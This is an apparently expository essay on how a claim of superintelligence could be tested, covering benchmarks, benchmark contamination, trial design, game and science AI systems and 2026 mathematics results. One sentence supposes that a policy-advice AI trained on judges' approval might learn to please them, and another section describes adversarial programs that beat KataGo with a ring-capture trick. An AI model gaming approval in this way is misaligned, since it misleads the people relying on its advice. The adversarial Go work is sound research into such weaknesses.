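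Judges need to see every forecast, not a selection. A swindler could tell half of 1,024 people by letter that a share price will rise and the other half that it will fall, then write again only to those who received the correct prediction. After ten rounds, one person would have seen ten correct forecasts in a row.

Policy advice is much harder to check. Suppose a machine advises a government to abolish a tax, and the economy grows by 3% the next year. Growth might have been 4% with the tax in place, and nobody can rerun the year to find out. Other effects could take decades to appear, and people may disagree about whether growth was the right aim. Judges can say whether they found the advice persuasive, but a machine better than people at nearly everything would also be better at persuading them to accept bad advice. Researchers can test some policies in randomly chosen towns, but they can't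 test a decision to go to war that way.

AI systems can learn more easily where answers are easy to check, because learning by trial and error requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. Superhuman results in mathematics or games may therefore reveal little about how good a system is at work that can't be scored reliably.

### Could inspectors tell from the program?

Judges could skip the trial if they could tell from a program's code whether it was superintelligent. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can determine from a program's code whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what the program outputs for each input and some programs have it while others don't.

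His theorem builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose inspectors had a checker that could identify every superintelligent program from its code. To find out whether any program P stops, they could write a combined program that runs P and then, if P stops, behaves exactly like a superintelligent program S. The combined program would give all of S's answers if P stops and no answers if it doesn't. The inspectors could therefore use the checker to find out whether P stops, which Turing proved impossible.

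The argument needs S to exist. If no program could be superintelligent, a checker that always answered "no" would never be wrong.

The combined program also shows a weakness in the argument. If P takes a billion years to stop, the combined program will eventually give the same answers as S, but few people would call it intelligent. Fox makes a similar point by imagining a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question. He thinks intelligence depends partly on speed, and Rice's theorem does not cover properties that depend on speed. He therefore rejects a 2021 argument by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that no general procedure could decide whether any given machine is intelligent. Fox shows only that Rice's theorem alone does not rule out such a procedure, not that one exists.

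The theorem also doesn't prevent people from judging particular programs. Anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" isn't superintelligent. Inspectors can also run a program on a fixed list of tasks with a time limit. The results won't establish for certain how it would do on every other task, but they can provide good statistical evidence.

If a system succeeds at all of 300 tasks drawn at random from a large collection, testers can be about 95% confident that it would fail at no more than 1% of the collection. Similarly, if a machine and a human team were equally good, the machine would have about a one in a million chance of winning 20 contests out of 20, and a 2% chance of winning at least 15. These calculations apply only to tasks like the ones in the collection, so it matters a lot who assembles it.

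### How high do the existing yardsticks go?

Several researchers have proposed scales for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts systems by how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median adult who has the relevant skill, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A system at Level 5, the highest, "outperforms 100% of humans", and the paper counts it as a superintelligence if it is also general.

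Level 5 resembles Good's individual standard, but it doesn't specify how far ahead the machine must be. A sprinter who breaks the world record by a hundredth of a second has outperformed 100% of humans, but nobody would say she greatly exceeds them all. Morris and colleagues also deliberately don't propose a test. They leave open which tasks it should include and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high and probably below 100%.

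*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human thinking into ten abilities to test, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The list is based on a theory that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

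The scale is useful for finding gaps in a system's abilities, but it cannot measure superintelligence, because a machine that barely matched the educated adult and one far beyond every human would both score 100%. Julian Stanley had the same problem with ordinary school tests. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but do not try to measure superintelligence itself. They warn that the total score can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to store new memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the precise human comparison but criticizes the definition for not specifying whether doing well when prompted is enough.

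*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) comes closer to what a trial needs. A superintelligence has to beat groups of experts in every family of tasks, under the same constraints and price limits, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. For each family, the margin is

*m* = average lead ÷ (*s* / √*n*),

where *n* is the number of tasks and *s* is the standard deviation of the machine's lead from task to task. The suggested threshold is *m* = 2. If a machine leads by an average of 4 points over 25 tasks, and *s* is 10, then *m* is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and it passes. But over 10,000 tasks it would pass with an average lead of only 0.2 points. The formula tells us whether a lead is real, not whether it is large. The scale also requires sustained self-improvement, which Bostrom's definition does not.

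*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the most demanding standard. To qualify as superintelligent, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It must also finish much sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time. The paper fixes the technology at 2010 because better tools make people more capable. Without a fixed date, people could in theory match any superintelligence by building one of their own and asking it for the answer.

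| Yardstick | Whom the machine must match or beat | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 100% | One highly proficient, well-educated adult | It only has to match them |
| *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* | A representative rational player | Better in at least one game and never worse |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Every individual human | Any margin |
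| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Groups of experts | A statistically reliable margin |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Reliably better, in about a tenth of the time |

Nobody could run the last comparison as an experiment, because twenty thousand experts working for ten years would put 200,000 years of labour into one problem. Testers could instead train a system only on material from before 2010 and ask it to reach a field's main results of the following decade. In 2012, for example, biochemists showed that they could program a bacterial enzyme to cut DNA at a place of their choosing. A system that worked out this and the field's other major advances from earlier papers would have matched a whole research community. But one later paper left in the training data by mistake could spoil the test.

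### When a high score misleads

Contamination (the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data) and faulty grading have both spoiled real tests. Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies widely used to measure progress.

Each problem comes from a real bug in an open-source project. The system gets the code and a description of the bug, and has to write a fix. Hidden automated tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers checking each one.

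In February 2026, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or machine.

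Some of the hidden tests were too strict. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for work that nobody had asked for. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three faults together, and the tests covered all three even though the description mentioned only one.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set. An ideal programmer who couldn't guess the unstated requirements would therefore score at most about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. A score of 95% would have been a reason to suspect contamination rather than a sign of better programming.

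OpenAI found contamination as well. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that setting. Auditors then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google. For at least some of the tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem's wording. Google's model reproduced one problem and its repair when given only an identification code.

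OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that they passed incomplete repairs. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a system that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the faults, because its own models did well on these tests.

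Hendrycks and colleagues suggest detecting contamination by rewording the questions or replacing them with similar ones. If a system's score falls from 90% to 60% when only the wording changes, it was probably relying on memory. Faulty grading is harder to avoid above the human level, because people write the answer key. If 5% of their answers are wrong, a perfect machine will score 95%, and a machine that makes the same mistakes as the examiners will score higher.

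### Do the goalposts keep moving?

Defenders of AI often complain that critics set a test and then, once a machine passes it, say the test never mattered. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost". Fox recalls confident claims that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go, and machines have since done both.

Critics reply, often correctly, that the earlier tests were poor proxies for general intelligence. In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Morris and colleagues observe that in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Some users came to believe it understood them. Chess was also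 a poor proxy, because specialised programs could play it well without general intelligence.

Critics have good reason to abandon a test if they can name an ability it was supposed to detect and show that a machine passed without it. Merely saying that the machine's performance "isn't real intelligence" is a much weaker reason. Even when critics are right to drop a test, the result is still evidence of what the machine can do on that task.

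People also lower or raise the bar for other reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered counting an AI as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit, although a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe helped write both the 2023 paper, which requires a superintelligence to outperform every individual, and *From AGI to ASI*, which requires it to outperform tens of thousands of experts. The later paper explains that the higher bar avoids having to separate individuals from groups, but a company that had been aiming for the earlier standard, Level 5, could still call the change unfair. Both sides can avoid this argument by writing down in advance what result would change their minds. Testers could still add new tasks if they kept the same standard.

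### Six conditions for a convincing trial

To rule out the likeliest alternative explanations for a machine's success, a trial should meet six conditions:

1. The tasks are new. Outside specialists write them and keep them secret until the trial, so that neither the machine nor its makers can prepare the answers.
2. Independent people check the results. They have no stake in the outcome, they see every attempt, including the failures, and they publish the records. Where they can, they rely on proof checkers, experiments and measurements instead of opinions.
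3. The machine competes against the best human teams, and it has to win by a wide margin that both sides have agreed beforehand.
4. Both sides have equal resources, including the same data, equipment and budget for experiments.
5. The tasks cover nearly the whole range of intellectual work. Testers include work that is hard to check and look for tasks that they expect the machine to fail.
6. The machine gets credit only for its own work, not for ideas or choices supplied by the engineers around it.

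The fourth condition should not limit the machine to the roughly 20 watts a human brain uses, because its processors are part of the machine, as a brain is part of a person. A superintelligence that cost a billion dollars an hour to run would still prove that superintelligence is possible. But if the machine could run a thousand laboratory experiments and the people only ten, the machine might do better only because it ran more experiments.

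Testers also have to decide which tools the people may use. Morris and colleagues leave this open and suggest that it may depend on the task. They say the fairest comparison for a self-driving car may be a driver with modern safety aids. The simplest rule for a trial of superintelligence would be to allow ordinary software but no general-purpose AI, since a team that used one might be submitting another machine's work instead of its own.

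### An imagined trial

Suppose a company claims to have built a superintelligence, and a group of national science academies agrees to test it. The academies choose 40 fields, including bridge design, chemistry, tax law and comedy writing, and write ten new tasks for each. In every field, the machine competes against a team of ten leading specialists, who have three weeks per task and can win large prizes.

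To define "greatly exceeds", the academies also give the same tasks to teams of recent graduates. On at least nine out of ten tasks, the machine must beat the specialists by at least as much as the specialists beat the graduates. Suppose the graduates design a safe bridge that needs 1,200 tonnes of steel and the specialists design one that needs 1,000. The machine must design one that needs 800 or less. If physics rules out a safe bridge with less than 950 tonnes, the task leaves too little room for improvement to show superintelligence, and the academies must replace it.

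When the results come in, the machine appears to have met the standard in 37 of the 40 fields. The academies then go through the records:

| What they find | Fields they discount | Fields left |
|---|---|---|
| The machine appears to meet the standard | | 37 |
| Several chemistry and tax-law tasks closely match unpublished theses in the training data | 2 | 35 |
| Company engineers chose the best of hundreds of drafts before handing in the work | 4 | 31 |
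| Judges preferred the machine's policy advice, but nobody can show that it was better | 3 | 28 |

The policy advice covered health, defence and education. The academies conclude that they cannot yet tell whether the machine gives good advice in these fields. The four fields in which engineers chose the drafts are easier to settle, because the company can repeat those tasks and let the machine choose.

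The company has shown that one machine can greatly outperform small teams of the best specialists in 28 of 40 fields, or 70%. This does not demonstrate superiority in virtually all domains, but it would refute anyone who thought human ability was close to the limit in all 28.

A clean win in all 40 fields would be very strong evidence that a machine can be superintelligent by the individual standard, but it would not show whether a machine can meet the collective threshold. Ten people working for three weeks put in about seven months of labour between them, far less than the 200,000 years in the example based on *From AGI to ASI*.

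### What would support impossibility?

If the machine had lost in every field, the trial would have shown at most that this machine wasn't a superintelligence, because poor testing can also produce a poor result. Morris and colleagues think that the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw at an expert level, but that most users got worse pictures because good instructions were hard to write.

Many failures would be more informative than one, especially if well-funded groups had tried very different designs for decades. The most informative result would be if all of these designs improved steadily and then stalled near the level of the best people, on tasks where much better performance is possible, no matter how much data and computing power their makers added.

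If AI systems appeared to stall at the human level, researchers would need to rule out two simpler explanations. A test that can't measure performance above the human level would make every system seem to stall there. A system that learns by imitating people may also stop improving once it matches its examples, so researchers would have to try systems that learn from the results of their own actions.

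An unavoidable trade-off between abilities would also be evidence against superintelligence. Kelly's claim that nobody can optimise everything would look much stronger if every gain in mathematics beyond the human level made a system worse at judging people, even when engineers made it larger or joined it to a system specialised in judging people. A discovery that human thought depends on a physical process no machine could reproduce would count against superintelligent machines, though not against enhanced brains. A theorem or law of nature that put the limit close to human ability would settle the matter without any test.

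### Would the proof come too late?

One objection to such a strict standard is that a conclusive demonstration might arrive too late to act on. The imagined trial takes at least 30 weeks, and its longer forecasts could take years to resolve. Meanwhile, the company could put the machine to work, and its rivals could build their own.

Governments have good reason not to wait for the trial before making safety decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues list several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can create a virus capable of causing a pandemic and one that can carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids. Neither would need to be better than people at tax law or comedy, so a government that waited for an AI to win in 40 fields could miss both.

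The objection that there is no time to wait for evidence doesn't lower the standard of proof for superintelligence, because people can raise it whether or not they are right. Governments and companies could instead agree beforehand on narrower results that would trigger particular precautions, and keep the full trial for deciding whether a machine is superintelligent.

Volcanologists have long worked this way. In 1991, those monitoring Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines used a five-level alert scale, where level 5 meant an eruption was in progress. Officials began evacuating people at lower alert levels, and tens of thousands had left by the main eruption on 15 June.

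## What does superhuman performance in games and science prove?

Machines already outperform every human in a few fields, and some of their best-known victories came in public under agreed rules. The winners were specialised systems, so each shows that superhuman ability is possible in one domain. Whether they support any broader claim depends on how engineers produced that ability and whether the same methods would work elsewhere.

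### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. People have played it for more than 2,500 years. Go has far more possible positions than the observable universe has atoms, so no program can search them all. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, and won four.

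AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search through possible sequences of moves. DeepMind trained one network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games until it predicted the human move 57% of the time, then improved it through games against earlier versions of itself. The other network estimated who would win from a given position. During play, the search used the first network to select moves to examine and the second to evaluate the positions that followed.

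In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move was one it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Commentators suspected a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win. Lee won the fourth game after an equally unexpected move of his own. In 2017 a stronger version beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0, and also beat a team of five Chinese professionals.

Later that year DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, only on games against itself. After three days of training, it beat the 2016 version of AlphaGo 100–0. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse.

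AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It started with random moves and repeated a simple cycle:

1. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search looks ahead from those suggestions and usually finds a better move.
3. The program plays the move, and continues in this way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network to suggest what the search chose and to predict who won.

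AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on about 5,000 specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, a champion chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, so it must have won by judging positions better.

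Anyone can now download a Go program stronger than every professional, and professionals train with such programs. Stockfish's developers added a neural network to their chess program in 2020.

### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In CASP, a contest held every two years, research teams try to predict the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. Laboratories have already measured these shapes but not yet published them.

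The main score averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. If those percentages are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 89.5. The organisers treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest group of proteins it scored 87, whereas the best team two years earlier scored about 60.

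"Superhuman" has a slightly different meaning for AlphaFold, because nobody could ever work out these protein shapes by thought alone. AlphaFold was compared with teams of experts who used their own software. The biologist Andrei Lupas had spent about ten years trying to determine one protein's structure from X-ray data, and with AlphaFold's prediction his group finished in half an hour.

DeepMind and its partners have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Predicting the shape of a single, stable protein is now largely routine. Proteins that change shape are still hard to predict, as are molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA.

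### How far ahead are chess engines?

Chess ratings put a number on the difference between people and machines. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is *D* points lower than the opponent's can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw ½.

Gukesh Dommaraju, who entered the 2026 title match as world chess champion, was rated 2710 that November, according to Sportal.bg's *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион* (2026). The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 on the May blitz list of CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against each other.

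| Player facing Stockfish | Rating deficit | Expected score per game | Games needed to expect one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen at his peak | 910 | 0.5% | About 190 |
| Gukesh | 1,082 | 0.2% | About 510 |

These figures are rough because the programs on the list never play people, so their ratings may not match the human scale. The newer Stockfish 18 is rated 4103 on CCRL's list for a form of chess with shuffled starting positions, and much of that difference probably comes from the list rather than the program. But even if Stockfish's blitz rating were 300 points too high on the human scale, Gukesh could still expect only one point from about 90 games.

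### Giving grandmasters an extra piece

Giving the human a head start measures the difference more directly. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and its developers run versions that start without a knight, a rook or the queen. Between players of equal strength, the one missing a knight normally loses.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the elite grandmaster David Navara beat an early version of Leela 7–3 in March 2024, when it played without one of its knights. The developers then trained a network specifically for handicap games. That December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, lost to the new network 9.5–4.5.

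| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each human player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8.5–0.5 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz, a few minutes | 14–2 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, former US champion | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
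| A rook | 17 players with ratings from 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicap programs on his home computers, reports the Nakamura results in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's account of the games with Benjamin and Caruana.

The last row is from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Humans won five of the 31 games at rook odds, and every winner played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by the chess site Lichess. The report estimates that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2400 if it gives up a rook, and about 2600 if it gives up a knight, which is a smaller handicap. By those estimates, the world's best players would still beat Leela at knight odds if they had enough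 time.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a blitz challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Grandmasters and other masters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player and an extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead of Leela, by 20 to 14.

Handicap games measure how much missing material better play can make up for against opponents who make mistakes. A perfect opponent would presumably win every game with an extra knight. Kaufman (2025), discussing the Benjamin match, explains that the program plays worse against people if it searches too deeply. A deep search finds that every move loses to perfect replies, so the program picks the move that delays defeat longest instead of one that a human would find hard to answer.

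The results are also relevant to Cegłowski's doubt that the more intelligent side always gets its way. A much stronger player can overcome a large material disadvantage, but not as large a one when the opponent has time to think.

### Can people learn what AlphaZero knows?

Superhuman play might consist only of calculations too long for anyone to follow, or it might include ideas that people could use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

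Researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and searched the network's internal activity for simple patterns, or candidate "concepts", that distinguished the two. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that mostly chose different moves could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns found in human games accounted for them too well.

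The grandmasters first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts each, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each percentage is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the fourth grandmaster's improvement was one extra puzzle. Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. The study had no comparison group who practised without those solutions, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The study is therefore modest evidence that top players can learn from a superhuman program.

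One of the ideas was to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a lasting advantage in position rather than an immediate attack. Chess teaching normally warns against such a trade. The grandmasters could follow the idea once they saw it, but this doesn't show that people can understand everything a superhuman system does. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, and in one of them the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. Nobody has found a principle that explains most of those moves.

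### Beating a superhuman Go program with bad Go

A machine can be far better than people at a game and still have a weakness that no competent person would share. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The trained program could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the network's internal workings.

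The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end games too early, which worked only when KataGo played with little or no search. The researchers added a rule to block this and trained a new attacker. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, apparently because KataGo did not detect the danger until too late. This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

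The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily, so the three cannot be ranked in a single order of Go skill. People could also copy the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo program.

Repairs have only partly worked so far. KataGo's developers added examples of the trap to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that attackers could still exploit the same basic weakness. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including a different kind of neural network and repeated training against new attackers. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers won most of their games against every defended program.

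KataGo learned by playing against itself, and such rings presumably rarely mattered in those games. Practice can therefore produce superhuman play in ordinary positions but leave serious gaps in unusual ones. Such gaps are a bigger problem in open-ended work, where a system is bound to face situations its training never covered.

KataGo's weakness shows that a system can have a long winning record against people in a game and still have serious weaknesses in that game. It doesn't show that human ability is a limit for AI, since no human beats KataGo by playing better Go.

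### AlphaEvolve and new mathematics

Go and chess programs find new moves in games that people invented. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has produced new results in mathematics and computing.

AlphaEvolve, described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), combines a language model with a method based on natural selection. It keeps a collection of computer programs, each representing a possible solution to a problem. The language model changes some of the better programs, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. The model can suggest many bad ideas without harm because the evaluator rejects them.

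AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The school method takes 64, and a method Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. The new method can also be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five rounds of it use about 90% as many multiplications as five rounds of Strassen's, since (48/49)^5 ≈ 0.90.

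Contamination cannot easily explain this result, because nobody had published a 48-step method of this kind for the model to memorise. Anyone with suitable software can also confirm the result by checking the algebra.

People still chose the problems and wrote the evaluators, which was often difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring to guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. If a problem's score leaves out a requirement, the search can find an answer that scores well but is useless.

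*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version of this approach that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, so the approach doesn't depend on one company's secret system. Such systems show that a machine can find something new in a well-defined problem, but not that it can decide which problems are worth solving.

### Does the lesson extend to open-ended work?

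In all these domains, it turned out to be possible to outperform the best humans. Go is the most striking case, because people had studied it for more than two thousand years and AlphaGo Zero overtook them within days. A long history of human effort is therefore poor evidence that people have come close to the best possible performance.

These systems also had two advantages that many kinds of work don't offer: plenty of cheap practice and a clear score.

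| System | Practice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 44 million chess games against itself | Win, draw or loss |
| AlphaFold 2 | About 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured | Closeness to the measured shape |
| AlphaEvolve | Large numbers of trial programs | The evaluator's result |

AlphaFold's practice was cheap only for DeepMind. Biologists had spent decades measuring the structures and had put them in a public database.

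A machine could not learn to develop drugs the way AlphaZero learned chess. If it needed 44 million two-year clinical trials and people ran 1,000 at a time, the training would take 88,000 years. Policy advice has no reliable score, and a machine that learned from judges' approval might learn only to please them.

The successes are also a biased sample, because researchers often choose problems that suit their methods. Even in games, machines have not always surpassed the best people. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players of the video game StarCraft II, but DeepMind did not show that it could beat the best players.

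Defenders can reply that the methods are more general than the individual victories suggest. AlphaZero used one learning procedure for three games. Its successor MuZero, which had to learn how each game behaved, matched AlphaZero at chess and learned to play dozens of Atari video games. But it still needed a great deal of practice and a score to learn from.

Much open-ended work also contains parts that computers can check. Software can test whether a bridge design would bear a load, but not whether the town needs a bridge. Language models have improved quickly in mathematics partly because developers can train them on problems with checkable answers. The most important uncertainty in extending the lesson to other work is whether skills learned this way carry over to tasks without a clear score.

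If engineers joined specialised systems together, they would still need a way to give them practice and score their performance in fields such as comedy and diplomacy. Some part of the combined system would also have to divide unfamiliar problems among the component systems, which is itself open-ended work.

These difficulties concern how to train a superintelligence, not whether one can exist. People learn diplomacy and scientific judgement from slow, unclear feedback, so some physical systems can learn this way. A superintelligence would have to learn more from such feedback than the best people do, or find a way to need less of it.

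AlphaZero gives little reason to expect machines to excel where practice is limited, since it played 44 million games to master chess, while a grandmaster plays perhaps tens of thousands in a lifetime. But in 2021 EfficientZero outscored human testers, on average, across 26 Atari games after the equivalent of about two hours' play at each. This shows that machines can learn from much less practice. Because Atari games keep score, it doesn't show that machines can learn without a clear score.

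## How close do the general-purpose systems of 2026 come to a demonstration?

Nobody has put a general-purpose system through a trial that meets all six conditions. But in 2026 language models with tools solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, and software checked some of the proofs more strictly than referees usually can. The models' record outside mathematics is much more mixed.

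Most of the results come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has stronger models that it has not released. Its earlier models include GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models are all versions of Claude, with names such as Opus, Fable and Mythos.

### Mathematics with and without an answer key

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, an organisation that tests AI systems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on the current 43-problem version, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

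OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, could see 28 of the 48 problems in an earlier version of Tier 4, with their solutions. That access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5 Pro, an older model, which in two runs solved five of the 20 problems hidden from OpenAI and three of the other 28. Astra missed about one problem in 43, so it must have solved nearly all the hidden ones too.

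The larger limitation is that the test needs an answer key, so it includes only problems people had already solved. Astra can match a group of specialists, each working in their own field, which probably no single mathematician could do. But the test can't show whether Astra can surpass those specialists.

Unsolved problems have no such ceiling, and no known solution that could leak into the training data. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and 652 were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 of them, chosen for their interest and difficulty by Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems online. To solve one, a model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step.

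In the official run, each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five.

| Erdős problem | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
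|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on computing to get these five solutions, including the cost of 172 failed attempts at other problems. Companies rarely publish their failures in such detail.

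The official score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because Astra had to write everything in Lean. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The proof relied on a well-known result that was missing from Lean's library, so the Lean version had to include a full proof of that result.

GPT-5.4 Pro had also proved Erdős problem 1196, a conjecture about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Paying customers could use that model, so not every new proof needed a secret system.

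By 29 October, people and machines had together solved 17 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) traces many of those solutions to a single OpenAI release of proofs that month. Bloom had chosen problems whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of that standard before August.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

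The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can speed up without limit in a finite time. This is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems. The institute accepts a proof either that the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it (statement A or B) or that it can break down under a smooth outside force (statement C or D).

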